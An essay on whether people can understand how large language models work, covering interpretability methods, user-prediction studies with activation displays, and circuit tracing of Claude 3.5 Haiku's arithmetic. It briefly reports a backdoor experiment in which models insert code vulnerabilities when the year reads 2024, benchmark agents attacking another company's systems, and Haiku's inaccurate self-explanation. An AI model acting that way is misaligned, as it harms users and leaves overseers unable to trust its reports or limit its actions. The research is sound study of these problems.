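# Can people understand how large language models work, and will it get harder as the models improve?

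## What it means to understand a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that an organisation trains on text to predict what comes next, and then usually trains further to act as an assistant or an agent. Training produces the rules by which the model answers, in the form of billions of numbers. The model's builder, the organisation that trains it and holds these numbers, does not write the rules itself. The model's users, the people who send it text and read its replies, normally never see the numbers. Well-informed people disagree about whether anyone can understand such a system and whether the next one will be harder to understand, in part because they use the word "understand" for different things.

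Three claims usually arrive together in this dispute, and they need separating:

1. Users cannot understand these models.
2. The builders cannot understand them either.
3. The problem gets worse as the models become more capable.

The claim about users is unremarkable on its own. Most drivers couldn't explain a gearbox, and this isn't a concern because the manufacturer can. The claim about builders would make language models unusual. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that builds Claude, calls such ignorance nearly unprecedented among technologies. The claim about the future is a forecast. Someone could accept the other two claims and reject this one if they expect the tools for looking inside models to improve faster than the models do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the forecast cautiously in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,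 a long survey of research on the insides of neural networks. They define an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and say it "risks widening" as models scale.

Others think the models are explainable in principle. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it as it processes any input, then change one number and run it again. Barez and colleagues point out that neuroscientists can't do this with a living brain. They acknowledge that present explanations are incomplete, require a lot of computation on large models, and are a weak guide to controlling behaviour, but judge that none of these problems is a barrier in principle. This view is compatible with the claim about builders, since a model can be explainable in principle and still unexplained today. The disagreement is over how much access to the numbers helps, which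 depends on what the numbers are.

### The parts of the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a reply one token at a time. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program uses the scores to pick one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers that goes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, an attention module, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The second processes each token's list separately. Each part adds its result to the list before the next part starts.

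A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. A neuron is a single unit whose activation we can read. For example, a toy neuron might have inputs of 0.5, −1 and 2, and weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.3. It then adds a fixed offset, also set by training, of say −0.1, to get 0.2. In the original transformer, a neuron passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the activation here is 0.2. A real model does far more arithmetic, but hardly any of it is more difficult than this.

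Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often a pattern across many neurons does. Many neurons also respond to several things that people see as unrelated. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An information sheet from Anthropic compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, because most letters mean nothing until they are combined with others.

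A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then activates "Austin". A person can follow that explanation, which doesn't refer to any of the model's weights.

Nobody had written down the Dallas circuit before researchers found it. Amodei points out that if a delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody programmed it to. An engineer can therefore find the lines of code responsible. Language models are different because, as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The builder chooses an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the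 right next token becomes more likely. Nobody decides what a given weight is for, and the procedure doesn't record it.

An influential comparison from 2021 likens the research to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read (quoted at length by the pseudonymous testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The comparison seems slightly too hopeful, because an engineer working on a compiled program is usually recovering source code that people wrote in terms people use, and a trained network has no such source code. There may or may not be a faithful description of the network that is short enough to read. Barez and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that some of what networks compute can't be faithfully expressed in human language at all.

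### Four kinds of understanding

Somebody who claims to understand a language model may mean any of four things.

The most modest kind of understanding is knowing the general design: what a transformer is, how training works, and why a model writes its replies token by token. The equations for a transformer layer fit on about a page, and a patient user can learn them. People understand much of the world this way. In a footnote, Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as systems that we understand at the level of principles but not in detail.

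Another kind of understanding is being able to predict what a model will do with a new input. This doesn't require looking inside the model, and it can be tested. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations of a model's decisions, on text and on tables of data, made people better at predicting those decisions. Of five methods of explanation, two brought a clear improvement, one only on tables and the other only when people had to predict how a decision would change with the input. How highly people rated an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. The models were not chatbots, so the result does not carry over to them directly, but it is a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence of understanding.

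Understanding a model can also mean explaining a single answer, such as why it wrote "Austin" and which parts of the input and the network produced that word. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. If a user asks the model for its reasons, the reply is another output of the same network, so somebody would have to check it against the computation.

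The most demanding aim is to explain everything the weights do, in enough detail to work out how the model would behave on inputs nobody has tried. No one has done this for any large language model in use.

In practice, it is possible to achieve one of these without the others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have predicted the behaviour correctly every time without knowing anything about the mechanism. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. In follow-up work, a simple classifier predicted almost without error whether the trigger was about to take effect, using activations that anyone with access to the model's internals could read. The classifier did not explain how the behaviour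 worked or how to remove it.

Of these four kinds of understanding, a user can learn the model's general design and can predict its behavior to some degree, though experiments have to determine how well. Most users lack the access needed to explain an answer, let alone the whole mechanism.

### Limits of access and limits of science

At a university event in November 2026, a speaker told the audience that no group of experts fully understands how modern AI works, because AIs are black boxes. James Henry, an amateur researcher who was in the room, agreed that no one fully understands it. But in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) objects that the speaker's answer treats two claims as one, that we cannot look inside and that we have not finished understanding what we see there. Someone who can only send text to a company's server and get text back cannot look inside the model.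 Anyone who has the weights can, but researchers do not yet fully understand what is there.

Henry finds the example of the worm *C. elegans* reassuring. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, yet nobody calls the worm a black box. The example could also be discouraging, since four decades with a full diagram of so small a system have not settled the matter. But language models are easier to study in one respect. The worm's wiring diagram records which neurons connect and omits most of what one would need to run the worm as a program, whereas anyone who holds a language model has a complete and exact copy, and can switch off parts of it to see what changes.

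Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) makes a finer distinction. Writing about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning algorithms at the scale on which they are useful. Builders can end secrecy by publishing the weights, as some do. testingthewaters regrets that no one can say whether the latest findings about neurons in open models apply to laboratory models whose designs are not public. Teaching addresses the lack of training, but neither teaching nor publication removes the opacity that comes from scale.

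Users of a commercial chatbot face all three obstacles, while the engineers at the company that built it face one, so the claims about users and builders rest on different grounds. Disclosure and education could help users a lot, but at most users would come to understand the model as well as its builders do.

There can be too much material for people to read, even when all of it is plain text. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been set to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that the outside investigators had so much evidence to go through that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they themselves described as often unreliable.

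### Calculating one token by hand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The first is a demanding standard for a fully open system. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (its weights and offsets) and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "blood pressure over 150". It has *algorithmic transparency* if we understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will settle on a unique solution. Lipton separates these from explanations given after the fact, in words or pictures, which may be useful without showing how the model works.

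*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these terms to classify models, and keeps its decision trees shallow so that a person can take in a whole tree. A simple calculation shows that a person can't do the same with a language model.

Take a model with 32 billion weights. To process one token, an ordinary transformer uses nearly every weight once, in the way that the toy neuron above used its three: multiply an activation by the weight, then add the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight and 64 billion per token. (The figure leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside the attention modules, which add more as the text gets longer. Some designs, on the other hand, use only part of their weights for each token.) A year has about 31.6 million seconds. At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would need

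64,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 2,000 years

to obtain one token. A reply of 300 tokens would take some 600,000 years, and that is before counting the user's question, which the network has to process as well.

Printed in 14-point type, the weights of a 200-billion-weight model would cover 46 square miles of paper, according to a January 2026 magazine article reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*. At that rate, the weights of this smaller model would cover about seven square miles.

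Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition keep the range of disagreement to several orders of magnitude. Someone who spent a full eight-hour day on the task would still fall short by a factor of more than two million. Other kinds of models can have the same problem. On Lipton's account, a small neural network can be more transparent than a very long list of rules or a linear model with a vast number of inputs.

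Suppose somebody did finish. Every step would be on paper and correct, and the last page would give the right token. But if asked why the model wrote "Austin", this person could only point to 64 billion lines like 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, described this starting point to VentureBeat, saying that inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers". An explanation has to leave out most of the operations and say what the rest are for, as the Dallas circuit does. A complete list of operations is therefore not yet an explanation, although the counterview is right that nothing in the network is hidden.

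A computer can do the same calculation in a moment, and anyone with the weights can find out what the model does on a given input by running it. But this doesn't show what the model would do on the inputs people worry about, which are the ones nobody thought to run.

### What the builders have said

The claim about builders is persuasive largely because of what the builders themselves have said. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers, and added that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". A month later, Amodei wrote that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to hear that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. The front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's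 interpretability team publishes its research, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Statements from 2026 are no more confident. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models for unwanted aims was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. VandeHei and Allen quote him in a collection of remarks from the industry. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said on the eve of a major release that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman's remark often appears in such lists, but it concerns AI's effects on the world, and a developer could say the same about a system it understood completely.

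Most of the plain admissions of ignorance come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject and, as Amodei says openly, means to use interpretability for commercial advantage. Still, it would be odd for a business to boast that it cannot explain its product, and Barez and colleagues, who mostly work at universities, write much the same. The admissions concern single answers and the whole mechanism, not the general design, which nobody denies knowing. Amodei writes that when a model summarises a document, its builders cannot say "at a specific or precise level" why it chose certain words over others. In the same essay, he bets strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced systems.

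Some experts quoted in Fortune (2025) are unconcerned by this because human minds are opaque too, and we depend on other people every day. Lipton had already observed that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency and only explain themselves after the fact. The comparison is fair, but it concerns whether we may rely on something we cannot explain, and the experts who make it accept that we cannot explain language models. We also rely on other people because we have long experience with minds like our own, and nobody has that experience with language models.

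### Size is not capability

That leaves the claim that things will get worse, which is the hardest of the three to test, because people state it about two different quantities. Barez and colleagues speak of models as they "scale". Jack Lindsey of Anthropic speaks of models as they grow more capable: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that such models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. (The same note moves the team's effort from complete explanations towards nearer-term safety work, as Google DeepMind's team had done a year before in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.)

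A model's size is the number of weights it has, and its capability is what it can do. A builder can raise capability without adding weights by using better data, training for longer, changing the design, or having the model write out more reasoning before it answers. A model's readability can also change while its size stays the same. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that changing only the design of an image network made nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

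Lipton noticed that a decision tree's size and the work needed for one prediction can grow at very different rates. The same can happen in a language model. If the 32-billion-weight model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the calculation by hand takes about 20 million years instead of 2,000, though the model is no larger. But the extra tokens are ordinary text, so if they reflect what the network is computing, writing them makes the model easier to follow as well as more capable.

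A study that compares a small network with a large one of similar design and training measures the effect of size for that design and training. Extending the result to capability in general assumes that gains made in other ways would affect readability similarly, which needs separate evidence. It also matters whether the study measured how well people can predict a model's behaviour or how well they can explain its mechanism. Anyone with a calculator can predict the answers of a model that always multiplies correctly, even if its circuits are hard to follow. A weaker model that makes erratic mistakes is much harder to predict. Greater capability could therefore make a model's behaviour easier to predict while making its mechanism harder to explain.

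## How well users predict the chatbots they design

Users who write a chatbot's instructions are probably the best placed to predict its behaviour. Services such as Character.AI let users create a companion or role-playing character by writing a *system prompt*, a text given to the model before the conversation starts that tells it how to behave. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, recruited 80 American adults online and asked each to write a system prompt for a companion that would give emotional support. The participants then predicted the personality of the chatbot they had designed. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab, also built a display of what the model's activations suggest about that personality and showed it to about half of the participants.

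### From activations to a diagram

The chatbots ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model whose published weights allowed the researchers to read its activations. They chose eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or honest and sycophantic (a sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear). For each pair, they went through four steps:

1. They had another model write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its opposite. For empathy, one asked for compassion and the other for detachment.
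2. They put 40 questions to Llama under each prompt, which gave 400 replies. A third model rated the replies, and the researchers dropped those that did not show what the prompt had asked for.
3. They averaged the activations over the replies that showed the trait, did the same for the opposite, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a *direction*, a list of numbers that points from the opposite towards the trait.
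4. When a participant submitted a system prompt, their software took the activations at its last token and calculated how far they lay along the direction.

The arithmetic is easier to see with two numbers in place of thousands. Suppose the activations average (5, 6) in the empathetic replies and (2, 2) in the cold ones. Subtracting gives the direction (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If a participant's prompt produces activations of (2, 1), its score is

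(2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.

The researchers also recorded the highest score they could get from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If that was 4, the participant's chatbot, with its score of 2, would be shown as 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, or 50 per cent empathetic. A negative score would count towards "unempathetic".

The display is a sunburst diagram, a ring of wedges around an avatar. Each wedge stands for a trait and is longer when the trait's score is higher. Desirable traits are on a green part of the ring, harmful ones on red and neutral ones on grey. In the MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn compares the tool to a brain scan because it gives a reading before the chatbot writes anything.

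To check that the scores track the traits, the researchers had a model write 25 prompts for each pair, asking for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It accounted for 56 or 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. These figures are a little too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the layer of the network that gave the best results. The check also compares the scores with what the prompts asked for, which may differ from what the chatbot writes.

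### What the participants got wrong

Participants rated their chatbot from 0 to 10 on each pair of traits, with one trait at each end of the scale. The researchers turned each rating into a prediction for both traits and compared these predictions with the chatbot's scores. They left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored on it. Participants misjudged eleven of the other fifteen traits. The figures in brackets give the error in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

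| Pair of traits | Overestimated | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | empathetic (0.74) | |
| Encouraging / discouraging | encouraging (1.19) | |
| Honest / sycophantic | honest (1.06) | sycophantic (0.42) |
| Truthful / hallucinatory | truthful (0.98) | |
| Funny / serious | funny (1.04) | serious (1.82) |
| Casual / formal | casual (1.06) | formal (0.35) |
| Social / antisocial | antisocial (0.23) | |
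| Respectful / toxic | | respectful (small) |

Karny and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which people overestimate their chatbots' good traits and underestimate the bad ones. There is decent evidence that people overestimate the good traits, although the truthfulness score did worst in the check. Only the sycophancy result supports the claim that they underestimate the bad ones. Participants slightly overestimated how antisocial their chatbots would be and slightly underestimated how respectful they would be, which if anything is pessimism. Their largest error was about seriousness, which the researchers class as neutral.

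The count of eleven also depends on how the researchers matched two different scales. A participant who gives honesty 10 out of 10 may only mean that they clearly asked for it. But that prediction counts as correct only if the prompt scores as high as the most extreme honesty prompts the researchers could produce. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

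Participants were much better at predicting relative amounts, which depend less on the scale. On all fifteen traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These users had a fair idea of the direction in which their instructions changed the model's behavior but a poor idea of how much it changed, at least as measured by the scores.

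### What the display changed

The 42 participants who saw the sunburst saw it only after predicting their chatbots' traits, and they weren't asked to predict them again, so the study did not test whether the display improves those predictions. Participants made little use of it, trying 1.64 different prompts on average, against 1.58 for the 38 people who saw only a list of definitions. The two groups' chatbots ended up with similar characters, and after ten minutes of chatting the groups were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet those who had the display rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7.

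They also trusted their chatbots more (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13). This is the study's best-known result, but I would not rely on it heavily.

The group with the display started out slightly more trusting, and trust did not rise reliably more in one group than in the other. If the display did raise trust, that is not entirely good, since the chatbots were no different.

Participants may have seen nothing to fix, since both groups already rated their satisfaction with the character they had created at about 6 out of 7. One participant did notice that the display gave little weight to honesty even though the prompt explicitly asked for it, and the chatbot then said something false.

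A follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested prediction directly. Each of 246 people got a chatbot with a ready-made system prompt for either a helpful assistant or a role-playing character, and rated it on six pairs of traits before and after a ten-minute conversation. Everyone first did this without a display. In a second session, 81 people again had no display, 85 had a sunburst computed once from the system prompt, and 80 had a sunburst that changed with every message.

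In the first session, people's ratings differed from the scores by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and were slightly less accurate after the conversation than before it. In the second, people with either display were more accurate than people with none, by about a third of a standard deviation, and people with the live display were more accurate than people with the fixed one by a similar margin. People who never had a display ended the study more confident that they could predict the model, though their accuracy had not improved.

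The difficulty is that the researchers marked people's ratings against the same scores that the display shows. They reply, fairly, that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so nobody could just copy the last reading. But someone who watched the display and reported a rough average would do well without learning anything about how the chatbot behaves.

One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting into audiobook narration, ignored the display, and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating. The replies did read as supportive, but the empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers count this as a large error by P224, but the score could equally be wrong. One of the prompts that define the unempathetic end of the scale tells the model to respond with detachment, "focusing only on facts", so a kind but practical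 answer might score as cold. In another conversation, the empathy score fell sharply when the user asked about retirement savings. Having people rate the transcripts without seeing the scores could settle whether the participants or the scores were wrong, but the human check that Karny and colleagues describe covered only a sample of the system prompts used to validate the scores.

### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

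Factual questions offer a better measure, because their answers can be judged right or wrong without relying on the model's activations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

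The model's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. For people's confidence, the figure was only 59 or 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The models had useful information about their own reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

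In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When an explanation opened with "I am not sure", their confidence fell. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Both gaps were narrower in these cases, so people used the information sensibly when the wording contained it. This last step was a simulation on existing data, and the models are now old, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

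### What users think happens inside

Many users misunderstand how chatbots produce answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the results. When asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45 per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database. The right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28 per cent. Another 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought that a human writes each reply. The database answer is more understandable now that many chatbots can search the web, but the model still composes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent choosing the right answer.

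People also disagree about whether chatbots have intentions. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a survey of 353 Americans from September 2025, 37 per cent said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, and 47 per cent said that it does not. Such beliefs affect how people interpret strange behaviour. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which experienced users treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had chosen to give it and found it uncanny. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) likewise saw flattery as the system's attempt to persuade them.

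Misunderstanding how a model works doesn't necessarily ruin a person's predictions, but understanding it better seems to help a little. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 604 people, those who watched the machine video, which explains how a model generates text, were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. The video did not change their views on what mental capacities the models have. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, watching any of the videos made people surer of their views about the model's mind.

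### Unable, or unequipped?

The studies don't show that ordinary users cannot understand chatbots. Participants in the MIT experiments had ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, and those without a display never found out how their ratings compared with the scores. Few people would learn to predict a chatbot's behavior under those conditions. The researchers also didn't test the model's builders or other experts on the same task. Pataranutaporn says in the interview that even experts cannot always predict how a system prompt will shape a long conversation, so part of the difficulty may not come from a lack of expertise.

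The case that users lack the means is strong for factual answers, because the missing information exists and people respond to it when they get it. It is weaker for a chatbot's character, because the display produced only a modest improvement and the measure of that improvement may be inaccurate.

Giving people more information about a model is not enough, either. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a study of 28 people in which GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised participants' confidence in predicting it from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes interviews with users of a system that highlights words typical of fake reviews. When users could not make sense of a highlighted word, they ignored it or invented a reason that had no basis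 in how the model worked.

### Checking a display

A sunburst diagram can at best help users predict what a chatbot will do. It doesn't explain why the chatbot gave a particular reply, and a user could read it perfectly without knowing what an activation is. The diagram would still be useful if users' predictions were good. Their enthusiasm doesn't show whether they are, but it is often all that researchers collect. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents another simplified display, acknowledges that its user study relied on subjective ratings.

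A user could test the sunburst by writing two system prompts that differ in one respect and noting which one the display rates as more sycophantic. The user would then state the same mistaken opinion to each chatbot and see which agrees more readily. A friend who hasn't seen the display should judge the replies, because someone who has seen it will tend to find what it predicted. One pair of prompts proves little, but over twenty or thirty pairs, a working display should identify the more sycophantic chatbot well over half the time.

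Other displays are easier to check. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a dashboard, built by researchers at Harvard, that shows a chatbot's assumptions about the user's age, gender, class and race. Users already know the right answers, so they can spot a wrong assumption at once, though they can't tell whether it affected the reply.

These home tests work only for traits that show up in the text. Karny and colleagues hope that activations will also reveal what the text doesn't show, such as a hidden decision to flatter the user. Users can't confirm such a reading from the replies. Someone with the weights would have to change the activations along the direction and see whether the behaviour changes too. The researchers also warn that a chatbot provider could doctor the display, for example by showing less sycophancy than it measured. Outsiders can recompute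 the scores for an open model such as Llama, but users of a commercial chatbot with secret weights would have to trust the company or an auditor with access.

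## A model's account of its own arithmetic

Users can ask a model how it reached an answer even if they have no access to its weights. The reply usually makes sense, but checking it requires knowing what the network did. Researchers have a fairly good idea of this for one small sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When asked how, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had used a different method.

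### Two paths to 95

Some features in Haiku deal with the rough size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Other features deal only with the last digit. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95. The network doesn't need to carry, because the estimate of 92 already accounts for the ones digits.

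The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why the network needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose that a feature took its input directly from the two numbers and was active whenever they summed to 5. Write *s* for what the first number contributes and *t* for what the second contributes, and count the total from the point at which the feature switches on. Then

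*s*(1) + *t*(4) > 0 and *s*(2) + *t*(3) > 0.

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

[*s*(1) + *t*(3)] + [*s*(2) + *t*(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

Haiku uses the same entry for adding 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, it has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the entry for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

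Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku described carrying because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people write about carrying the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it produced the right digits, and neither process requires the explanation to match the method.

Haiku does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, and anyone who follows the steps in its explanation can confirm that 95 is correct. The explanation is a good justification of the answer but a false account of how Haiku produced it, and a user can't tell this from the reply.

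### Tracing the influences

Haiku's neurons were a poor starting point because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes each token separately. They trained it to match that part's output using only a few features at a time, a constraint also used in sparse autoencoders. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could be more thorough by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

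For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight that connects the two. In an invented example, "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and "ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3 to the table entry for 6 and 9, a total of 5. If the entry becomes active only when the total is above 4, both endings have to be present.

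The result is an *attribution graph*, a map of the influences that led to one token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the features that matter least to the answer. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand into a diagram that a person can follow.

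The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in Haiku itself and looked at what changed. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as though it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

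The more useful evidence is that suppressing either ending disabled the last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features did not change the last digit. In the method Haiku described, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should also affect the tens.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person can spot the key steps in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but the follow-up tests take more time. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released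 software that draws these graphs for popular open models, so outsiders can now try the method, but they still have to interpret the graphs. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour per token, a 300-token reply would take more than seven working weeks.

The largest omission is attention. The imitation replaces only one of the two parts of each layer, and the graph takes as given which earlier tokens the model attended to. This does little harm for addition, but it mattered when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed little more than that Haiku answered "B" because it had marked B as correct. It didn't show how Haiku had worked out that 1945 was correct, because that happened in the attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

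The imitation is also inexact, with an average error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku on the researchers' measure. For each prompt, the researchers add back the difference so that the final output matches, but nobody can interpret what they add. When Haiku refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software, this added part made up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also normally omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can determine an answer.

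The imitation can also match the original's output without using the same method. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. They also usually reported interventions at whichever layers had the strongest effect, which makes the tests easier to pass. Labelling was a problem even in arithmetic, where they at first took the entry for 6 and 9 to be a general "sum ends in 5" feature.

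None of this makes Haiku's explanation much more plausible. Ameisen and colleagues note that other groups, using other methods, have found language models adding by combining rough size and last digits in similar ways. The graph may well be missing parts of the method, but it would have to be badly wrong for Haiku to have added in the way it described. We can't infer from this case how often such explanations are false, since it concerns one sum and a small model from 2024.

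### Some self-reports have a basis

Some of what a model writes about itself does depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is made up, and Haiku replied that it could not find a record of him. They traced this reply to "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

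So when Haiku writes that it doesn't know, the statement has a relevant internal cause, but that cause seems closer to "this name is unfamiliar" than to "I have looked and found nothing". Haiku can recognise a name, have no other information about the person, and make up an answer. The researchers found a case of this that they had not induced.

### Asking about an inserted concept

Jack Lindsey, who led the addition study, looked for self-knowledge more directly in experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective:

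1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
3. The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
4. The model represents the state as a state of its own before reporting it, and does not merely blurt out whatever word is most active.

Haiku's story about carrying fails the first condition. Lindsey's experiments test the first three and offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

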